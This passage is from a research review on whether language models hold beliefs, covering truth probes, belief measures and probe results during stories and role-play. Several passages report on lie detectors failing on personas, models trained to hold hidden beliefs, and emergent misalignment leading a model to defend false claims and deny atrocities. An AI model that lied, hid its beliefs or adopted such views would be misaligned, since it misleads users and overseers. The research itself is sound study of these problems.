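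They think that further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, a model's states can acquire the function of being true, and so become beliefs. A camera feed, or training text that developers select for its truth, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that raters can only reward what the raters believe to be true. Their view also implies that two models could process "phlogiston does not exist" with identical activations, yet only one would believe it because of the purpose of its training, and no probe could detect the difference.

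For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. They ask the model whether *p* is the case, and define

*credence in p = a / (a + d)*,

where *a* is the total probability of answers that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and *d* is the total probability of answers that dissent. If a model gives 60% to assent, 20% to dissent and 20% to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. Sutradhar and Roger's comparison of "real" with "fictional" as the next word works in much the same way. Hofweber and colleagues note that their measure will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

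Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish whether language models represent the world from whether they have beliefs. They argue that the models do represent the world. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited those activations, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board.

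Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of belief open, because most theories also require beliefs to combine with desires to produce action. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. *Representationalists* also require internal states with the right causal role. Coding agents, which plan and carry out long programming tasks, seem to meet the interpretationist condition. But users set the agents' goals, the agents usually start each session with no memory of the last, and a small change in a prompt's wording can alter what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) is less cautious. It concludes that all viable theories that tie belief to behaviour, or to the best interpretation of behaviour, predict that agents built on language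 models have beliefs and desires.

### Who would hold the belief

If a chatbot says that Hogwarts is fictional, it is unclear what, if anything, believes it. Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. In their example, a chatbot playing Twenty Questions says that it has thought of an object and answers yes or no until the user gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, whereas a person would have had one object in mind throughout. Shanahan describes such models as playing a whole distribution of characters at once. In the game, each character has a different object in mind, and the conversation narrows down the possible characters.

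On this view, "Hogwarts is fictional" is a line that suits a helpful assistant, just as "metals lose phlogiston" suits Kirwan. The students who acted out a restaurant scene for Nichols and Stich knew that they were not in a restaurant. A model might have no such knowledge apart from the characters it plays. Any separation between modelling a concept and believing that it refers would then belong to the character. The assistant would leave Hogwarts off a list of real schools, but a character who believes in magic would include it. This also complicates lie detection, because the character may believe the falsehood it states. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many probes fail when a model plays a persona such as a conspiracy theorist.

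The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the question of whether models really believe anything by speaking of *quasi-beliefs*. A system has a quasi-belief that Hogwarts is fictional if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that chatbots have at least quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks these belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar answer to the problem of instability, in which each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Under this answer, if a user persuades a chatbot on Monday that Hogwarts is real, and it says in a new conversation on Tuesday that Hogwarts is fictional, the two statements come from different agents and neither has changed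 its mind.

There is also a dispute about whether the characters have minds. Jonathan Birch thinks the characters exist only in users' imaginations, partly because several models may contribute to a single conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model, because researchers can inspect its activations directly and it does little besides produce text. They want to find an internal marker of truth that helps to determine the output. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

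- *Accuracy.* The representation should mark mostly true claims as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers. Individual beliefs may still be false.
- *Coherence.* If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Its verdict should survive rewording, and it should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
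- *Uniformity.* Researchers should be able to read it in the same way whether the claim is about cities, numbers or people.
- *Use.* The model should rely on it in deciding what to say. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers alter the marker for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the advice should get worse.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers could not use what they learned about cities to find out what it believes about medicine. Current evidence on uniformity is not encouraging. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on a single task fail to generalise across layers, instructions and levels of difficulty.

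Probes can meet one standard and fail another. The same two philosophers had shown this a year earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which reconstructed two existing methods on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method trains a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed these probes, which were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject they had not seen in training. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing, as one would expect if the probes largely ignored the word "not". They added the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data, but the new probes were only 53–60% accurate on the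 negated facts. Probes of this kind can therefore be accurate on simple statements without being coherent.

Collin Burns and colleagues designed a method for training probes without labels. It gives the probe pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and rewards it for assigning them numbers that add up to about 1, with one high and the other low. In the reconstruction, the probes learned to do this, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. At the model's last layer, one probe gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to those with one, so it was detecting the word "not". This probe counted as coherent by the measure that Burns and colleagues used, despite its low accuracy.

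### Truth and what people commonly believe

Better training data could fix the trouble with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that some confusions would remain. To train a probe with labels, researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of. Most of those statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to scientists. A probe that detected "most people believe this" would do about as well on them as one that detected truth. Researchers could separate the two with claims on which experts and the public disagree, but they can still label only claims that somebody can settle. They therefore cannot label the claims on which they would most like to know what a model believes, such as the claim that people have free will.

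Training a probe without labels does not help distinguish a model's beliefs from common opinion. When most people share a view on a question, they accept one of two opposing statements and reject the other, so a probe for common opinion would also give one statement a high number and the other a low one. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) concedes that it is difficult to separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

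When people talk about fiction and leave out Lewis's prefix, "In such-and-such fiction", they assert things they do not believe. A probe could therefore track what people commonly assert rather than what they commonly believe.

Even a probe that detects truth perfectly might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says. All the information behind those predictions comes from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, and he keeps buying the wrong stocks. Similarly, a probe could extract truths from a model's activations even if the model never uses them as truths. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their standards for belief.

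Lie detectors have improved since 2023, but Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, finds that they still cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. The two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

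### A sense of belief that experiments can test

In a modest sense that experiments can test, a model believes a claim to the extent that it internally marks the claim as true, does so consistently across rewordings and related claims, and relies on that marking in what it says and infers. Researchers can use probes to test for the marking and steering to test whether the model relies on it. To test whether the claim affects the model's inferences, they can ask questions that bear on the claim without mentioning it. A model can believe something false in this sense, so researchers can also ask whether it has come to believe an implanted fact.

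An existence commitment is one kind of belief in this sense. The four standards are not enough to test for one because they do not mention fiction. A marker of truth could meet all four on ordinary facts and still mark statements about Sherlock Holmes as true, so researchers also have to check what the model infers about the real world from such statements.

This sense of belief does not require consciousness or training that aims at truth, so a model could have beliefs in this sense and lack them by Hofweber and colleagues' standard. It also leaves open how long a belief must last, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, and whose belief it is. If a chatbot consistently treats Hogwarts as fictional, the belief might belong to the model, to the assistant it is playing, or only to that conversation.

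## Probing single statements: true, false, impossible and fictional

The simplest way to look for a marker of truth is to give a model one sentence at a time, with no story or conversation around it, and read its activations. The first experiments used true and false sentences about real things. Later ones added sentences about impossible events, invented places and famous fictional places, which makes them more useful for judging whether models separate modelling a concept from believing that it refers.

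### A direction for truth

For *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short statements that a model should find easy to judge true or false. In one set, each statement places a city in a country. Statements in other sets translate Spanish words, compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") or add the word "not". Marks and Tegmark tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion *parameters*, the weights whose number is the usual measure of a model's size.

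To find out where in the network to look, Marks and Tegmark gave a model a prompt that ended by claiming that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict, then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one word position and one layer at a time, and recorded which copies pushed the verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations came from the end of the statement, including its full stop. The model seems to gather information about the whole sentence there, so they trained their probes on activations from that position.

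Their preferred probe compares two averages. Suppose a model had only two activations at the full stop. Two true statements produce (3, 1) and (5, 3), and their mean is (4, 2). Two false statements produce (0, 2) and (2, 0), and their mean is (1, 1). The truth direction *w* is the difference between the means, (3, 1). The boundary runs through the point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 1.5), so the constant *b* is −(3 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.5) = −9. A new statement with activations (4, 1) scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 − 9 = 4, which is above zero, so the probe classifies it as true. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

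In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Comparisons of numbers contain no information about what Spanish words such as "nariz" mean, so these probes must have picked up something that true statements on both subjects share.

Truth probes could instead be detecting probability, since true sentences are often likely ones. Negation helps to distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

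They also added the truth direction to the model's activations while it judged false translations. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training probes, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well. But the direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations, so this test distinguishes them less well than the classification results do.

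Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that such a direction may arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking truth helps a model predict text. A probe with two labels must label every sentence true or false, and training it on statements about cities and numbers does not settle how it should label a fictional one such as "Hogwarts is in Scotland".

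### Events that could not happen

Many stories describe impossible events, such as a boy flying on a broomstick. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate sentences by whether the events they describe are possible. They illustrate their four categories with ways to chill a drink. Using ice is *probable* and using snow is *improbable*. Using fire is *impossible* because it would break a law of nature. Using yesterday is *inconceivable* because yesterday isn't something anyone could use on a drink under any laws of nature.

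They used pairs of sentences that differ in category but are otherwise nearly identical, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable). They subtracted the activations at one sentence's full stop from those at the other's, then averaged these differences over all the pairs. This gave a *modal difference vector* for each of the six ways to pair the four categories. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one's activations lay further along the vector.

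The obvious alternative is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences. Lepori and colleagues tested both methods on three other collections of sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability on every pair of categories. Some sentences were designed to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, whereas a traveller could fund research, even though microscopes have more to do with research than travellers do. Sentence probability systematically failed on such pairs, but the vectors distinguished them well.

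Results for smaller models were mixed, and sentence probability distinguished probable sentences from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. The 2-billion-parameter threshold is approximate because it is based on only five models above it and six below, from several families.

The distinctions emerge in the same order with increasing model size, layer depth and training. Models first separate inconceivable events from all the others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also find it hard to tell the improbable from the impossible.

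The vectors also reflect human uncertainty. In one set of judgments, 100% of participants thought someone could stay awake for 5 hours, 53% for 5 days and 5% for 5 years. A statistical model that used the vectors from Google's Gemma-2-9B predicted 94%, 67% and 25%. A model that used sentence probability instead predicted about 60% for all three.

Lepori and colleagues also tried steering two small models with the vectors, as a preliminary check that the models use them. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events added, it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake". But the same steering led Llama-3.2-3B to complete "Someone treated the wound using a" with "Japanese" or "French", which looks more like a broken sentence than an impossible event. The unsteered models assigned the steered text lower and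 lower probability as the vector changed from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. The researchers expected this order, but broken sentences would also receive low probability.

Lepori and colleagues show that a model's activations distinguish possible events from impossible ones, but this does not separate fact from fiction, because many fictional events are possible. Sherlock Holmes plays the violin and rents rooms in London, both of which are probable events, so a model could have all six vectors and still believe that Holmes was a real detective. A vector for impossibility might respond to the flying broomsticks at Hogwarts but not to the exams. Impossible events can also involve things that exist, such as baking a cake inside a freezer.

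### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe with two labels will wrongly treat statements about made-up places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as true or false. They instead train three linear classifiers, each separating one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, and convert the three scores into probabilities. Their method uses every token in a statement instead of only the last, because "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until "Latvia" is added. In 16 models, they found a third signal, distinct from those for true and false.

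This third signal could mark only unfamiliar names, and then it would not mark well-known fiction such as Hogwarts. Dies and colleagues addressed this by adding familiar fiction to the same three subjects (cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words). They took fictional places from books, films and games, diseases and drugs from lists of fictional ones, and words from Roald Dahl ("Snozzberry is a type of berry") and the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. They compared these with statements about randomly generated names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". One set of generated names imitated the letter patterns of real names, and another imitated those of fictional names.

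They wanted to know whether treating made-up statements as true would disturb what 21 models accepted about the real world. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The main measure was the *retraction rate*:

*retraction rate = true statements accepted before but not after / true statements accepted before*

If a model accepts 80 of 100 true statements and later rejects 20 of those 80, its retraction rate is 20/80, or 25%. Statements it newly accepts do not affect the rate.

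In one version of the experiment, the researchers asked each model whether a real statement was true, false, or neither, then asked again with 100 made-up statements before the question. For cities, the median retraction rate was 27% with fictional statements and 51% or 53% with the two kinds of invented statements. For word meanings, it was 34% with fictional statements and 49% or 67% with invented ones. The difference was smaller for medical treatments.

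Text about made-up places changed the models' answers about real ones, which looks like a failure of contained use. But the retraction rate measures how often models stopped accepting statements like "The city of Surat is located in India", and an answer of "neither true nor false" counts as a retraction. It does not show that models came to believe in Bikini Bottom. After a hundred statements about unfamiliar places, a model might reasonably treat the next unfamiliar place as possibly made up too. The design also treats the fictional statements as true, whereas contained use concerns content that a model treats as fictional.

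### Moving the boundary without changing the model

In the other version of the experiment, Dies and colleagues used the three-way probe and left the models' input unchanged. They first trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with one group of made-up statements labelled as true. For cities, the first probes classified 12,391 true statements as true, counting each statement once for every model. After retraining with the fictional statements labelled as true, the probes no longer classified 271 of those 12,391 as true, a retraction rate of 2.2%. The table gives the rates for all 21 models together.

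| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medical treatments | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names that resemble real ones | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented names that resemble fictional ones | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Familiar fiction | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random noise | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Dies and colleagues conclude from both versions that unfamiliar statements generally disturb a model's beliefs more than familiar fiction does. The probing results support this for medical treatments but not for cities, where fictional places caused more than twice as many retractions as invented ones.

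These rates probably do not measure belief. When a model reads a hundred strange statements and then answers differently, at least its output has changed. Retraining a probe leaves the model unchanged, so it processes the same sentences with the same weights and produces the same activations. If the new probe no longer classifies "Surat is in India" as true, only the probe's decision boundary has moved.

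The noise condition strengthens this doubt. The researchers generated random activations with the same averages and spread as real ones, then labelled them as true. These activations don't correspond to any statement, so a model could not believe or disbelieve them. Yet they caused about as many retractions as invented drugs did, and more than twice as many as invented cities. With a difference-in-means probe like Marks and Tegmark's, retraction rates under noise ranged from about 30% to almost 100%. Dies and colleagues attribute that result to the probe rather than the models, because adding noise shifts the averages the probe relies on. The same explanation could account for much of the three-way probe's results, though its retraction rates are far lower.

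The rates measure how activations are laid out. The boundary can move to include fictional statements while keeping about 95–98% of the accepted truths on the true side. The truths that drop out are often ones we might expect to lie near a boundary. Some involve obscure words or ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru.

However, two opposite layouts could produce a low retraction rate. Fictional statements might occupy their own region, which the probe can add to "true" without disturbing the rest. Or they might lie among the true statements, so labelling them as true would also disturb very little. Only the first layout would be a status difference. The retraction rate cannot distinguish the two layouts because it counts only real truths. Researchers could test which is correct by training a probe to separate truth from everything else and counting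 how many new fictional statements it mistakes for true ones. Nutter and colleagues' probe for telling real entities from fictional ones is more direct evidence of a status difference than the retraction rate.

These experiments also don't test whether a model uses the same representation of something like Hogwarts when it tells a story as when it denies that the school exists, because each sentence appears on its own. Marks and Tegmark's probes work across several subjects, which is evidence of a shared marker of truth but not of a shared representation of any one thing.

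### Whether activations reveal more than answers

Probing would be most useful if a model's activations held information about truth that its answers do not reveal, and Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correctness Is a Direction* that they do. They took 50 questions with known answers and averaged the difference between a model's activations for the correct answer and for the wrong ones. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they compared using this direction to choose answers to new questions with choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, choosing by probability was right 29–40% of the time and choosing by the direction was right 72–81% of the time. On factual questions from other benchmarks, the improvement was up to 32 percentage points.

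These gains are large, but the comparison favours the activations. The probability of an answer measures how likely a model is to write those words, so a popular misconception can score highly even if the model would call it incorrect when asked. The direction was also fitted to 50 labelled examples from the same kind of test, so it could partly reflect how that test's correct answers are worded. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were close to perpendicular in most models. This counts against a single marker of truth that works the same way for every subject, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

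Studies with stronger comparisons find much less hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. Its stricter test used a puzzle about an ant walking on a grid, whose wrong answers can't be recognised from their wording. With short walks, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. When the walks were too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, the probe's advantage almost disappeared. So activations can reveal more than answers do, but apparently only when the model has worked out some of the solution.

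*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a task closer to testing for existence, in which the right label depends on whether an identifier occurs in a fixed knowledge base. Adding activations to information from the output raised the score by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gains were small because the output alone was almost enough to solve the task. The gains on multiple-choice questions were larger, at 0.03 and 0.06.

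*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also finds that activations add little to predictions of whether an answer is correct. The paper's explanation is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. But the model itself determines whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, so its activations must contain the difference.

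The same reasoning applies to fiction. Researchers usually train probes on labels for facts about the world, such as whether the English village of Ravenglass exists, and hope to learn what the model treats as real. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that such probes may capture the researchers' labels instead of the model's knowledge. For Hogwarts and Eton, the labels will nearly always match how the model treats them. They differ when a model is mistaken, for example when it takes a small real village like Ravenglass to be invented. A probe for whether a model treats something as real or fictional would therefore be more convincing if researchers trained it on how the model treats each thing and then checked it on the model's mistakes.

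### Questions about invented concepts

An older experiment compared what models say about whether a concept exists with how they answer questions that assume it does. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked models to make up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and to write multiple-choice questions about them as if they were real. The models wrote some questions directly and based others on a textbook paragraph they had first written about the concept. Other models, which had not seen the concepts before, then had to answer from the question alone.

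The 13 models, which included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, chose the question writer's answer 54% of the time on the first kind of question and 86% on the second, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. The correct option was often the longest, especially in questions based on a paragraph. This partly explains the models' scores, but always choosing the longest option would have scored lower. Zhou and colleagues suspect that similar training text led the models to make things up in similar ways.

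Answering a question about a nonexistent concept isn't always a mistake. A chemistry teacher might ask what phlogiston theory predicts, for example. The instructions also told the models to give only the letter of their choice, so the models may have gone along with the premise without believing it. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a fifth option saying that the question could not be answered because the concept did not exist. They also showed the models the textbook paragraphs and asked directly whether each described a real concept. The models identified invented concepts much more often when asked directly than by choosing the fifth option.

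The two tests used different material, which may account for some of the gap, since a whole paragraph can contain more signs that something is wrong than a single question does. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a status difference available and fail to use it, so direct questions about existence may overestimate contained use. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and the concepts were new to them, so the result does not show that a current model would make the same mistake about a familiar fictional place like Hogwarts.

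## Probing during stories, conversations and role-play

A language model can write that an invisible aether carries light, as many of Charles Darwin's contemporaries believed, or that it is a god. Two studies used truth probes to test whether a model's activations change along with its words in such cases, and their results seem to conflict. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some conversations reversed a probe, so that it scored false answers as true and true answers as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that a model could speak as Darwin while a probe's readings hardly changed.

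A model that played roles as Nichols and Stich's students did would go on marking the aether as false while it spoke as Darwin.

### Conversations that reverse a truth probe

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and they recorded the model's activations as it processed the answer. They trained a probe on these activations to score how factual an answer is, and summarised the scores as a *margin*:

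*margin = the sum, over all questions, of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)*

If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation swapped the two scores, the question would subtract 5. A negative margin means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual overall.

A short prompt made the margin negative. In the prompt, the user says that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model replies, for example, that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe then scored wrong answers to unrelated science questions above correct ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed.

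These probes may have learned only which answer the situation calls for, which is normally the true or ethical one. To guard against this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples, in which a user asks for backwards answers, to the training data. They labelled these examples by what is really true, so the new probe had to rely on something that stays the same when a user makes this request.

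They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions, but in both conversations it became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

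Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often they were correct:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

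The answer key marks a model correct if it denies having conscious experiences. Philosophers dispute that answer, so the chakras questions are the clearer test. The chakras conversation also made Gemma less accurate about what it is, so the role affected more than its main topic, although it barely affected answers about general science.

Other experiments suggest the probe follows the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speakers took turns. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says the conversation has been an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. A real change of belief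 would be unlikely to reverse with every message, and Lampinen and colleagues think the results fit the view that chatbots play characters. The probe reversed in a similar way when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so it made little difference whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation.

Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave similar but somewhat weaker results, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may have changed less because it follows long conversations less well, rather than because it is better at keeping fact and role apart. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it was unsuitable for the longer conversations because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no conversation beforehand.

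Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering Gemma. They found a direction in the activations just before the answer that predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation. A steering vector tested on short prompts may therefore have a different effect later in a chat. The experiment does not show whether Gemma relies on the direction used to compute the margins, because that direction comes from a different position in the text.

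### Stories change the probe less

The probe changed much less when similar material appeared in a story. In these tests, the user asks for a story and Gemma's reply contains one. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions related to the story hardly moved. After a story about a conscious language model that shares Gemma's name, it moved somewhat more, but still far less than after the conversations.

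This is fairly direct evidence of contained use, because the story fills the model's own turn, yet the probe does not then classify its claims as true. The story about the conscious model is the better comparison, since it shares a topic with the consciousness conversation. A civilisation inside the sun is so implausible that a model might reject it however the text presented it. However, there are only two stories, and they differ from the conversations in more than framing.

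Truth probes can also distinguish true from false claims *within* a fiction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical judgments and claims about fictional worlds, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. So a direction learned from ordinary facts also separates true from false statements about Middle-earth, as we would expect if the model reads them with Lewis's tacit prefix. But these results only compare true and false statements of the same kind, so they do not show whether the probe scores Frodo's journey as high as Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

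### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues chose characters from the past because it is fairly clear both what such people believed and what a modern model knows. For each character they used statements that differ in whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. Sturgeon and colleagues illustrate the four types with Darwin in about 1882:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
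|---|---|---|
| False today | *Era-believed:* the luminiferous aether transmits light | *Era-false:* the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | *Era-true:* species evolve by natural selection | *Era-disbelieved:* the continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both are false, so a probe that responds only to present-day truth should score them similarly. If playing Darwin raises the scores of only the era-believed statements, the role has affected what the probe registers as true. Each of the 15 personas had 120 statements of each kind. Ten personas were historical figures and five were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler.

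Sturgeon and colleagues changed the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in five ways:

- *System prompt.* Instructions at the start of the conversation describe the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- *In-context facts.* The prompt contains up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- *In-character finetuning.* The model trains on 300 answers written in the character's voice.
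- *Character training.* A short "constitution" sets out the character's voice and worldview. The model trains to prefer answers that fit it over its own ordinary answers, and then trains on descriptions of itself in the character's voice.
- *Emergent misalignment.* The model trains on bad medical advice and begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. This method does not use a historical character.

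The system prompt worked well at getting Llama to play the character. Llama answered every question about its identity in character, and a judge model rated how well its general outlook fit the character at 59 out of 100. In-character finetuning raised this rating to 87. With 32 in-context facts, Llama answered only half of the identity questions in character, so that method is a weaker test of role-play.

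Sturgeon and colleagues used probes built from Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. They applied the probes to the activations at the end of each new statement, and scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. After in-character finetuning, era-believed statements scored 0.43 on Llama and era-true statements scored 0.86. The era-believed score was already about 0.38 before finetuning, perhaps because old scientific errors sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods.

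The roles had a small, selective effect. On Llama, either a system prompt or in-character finetuning raised the scores of era-believed statements relative to era-false ones for all 15 personas. On Qwen, a system prompt and in-context facts each widened the gap by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Behavioural tests gave similar results. Sturgeon and colleagues had the persona assert a claim that people in its era believed, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After in-character finetuning, Llama stood by the claim only 14% of the time. They also asked questions whose answers depend on whether the claim is true, and Llama reasoned from the claim about a third of the time.

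In one reply quoted by Sturgeon and colleagues, the Darwin persona asserts that the aether exists and, when challenged, says that he is no physicist and should not have sounded so certain. Some of these retreats may simply be the model staying in character, because the finetuning description of Darwin calls him modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But modesty cannot explain all of them, since the personas stood by era-true claims 65% of the time.

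Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the two kinds of evidence for each statement. The personas defended about 7% of statements with low probe scores and 27% of those with high scores. However, this comparison used layer 30 of Llama, and they found that a probe trained on plain text could not distinguish true from false statements in chat format at layers 24 to 30. The results from layer 56 are more trustworthy because the probe worked in chat format there.

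Another of their probes distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. We would expect this result from a system that resembled the historian of chemistry. However, the model that wrote the statements was given different instructions for each set, so the probe might partly have detected differences in style.

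### Character training and emergent misalignment

Character training and emergent misalignment changed Llama's behaviour far more than in-character finetuning did. The probe figures below are from layer 56 and measure how far false claims moved towards "true" compared with control statements. For emergent misalignment, the probe figure covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the behavioural figures cover false claims on 13 subjects.

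| Training | Shift in probe score | Stands by false claims | Reasons from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character finetuning | −0.03 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.27 | 56% | 82% |

After character training, Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The character could not have known these truths, so denying them goes beyond repeating the character's errors. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that character training partly leads the model to adopt a worldview rather than only play a role.

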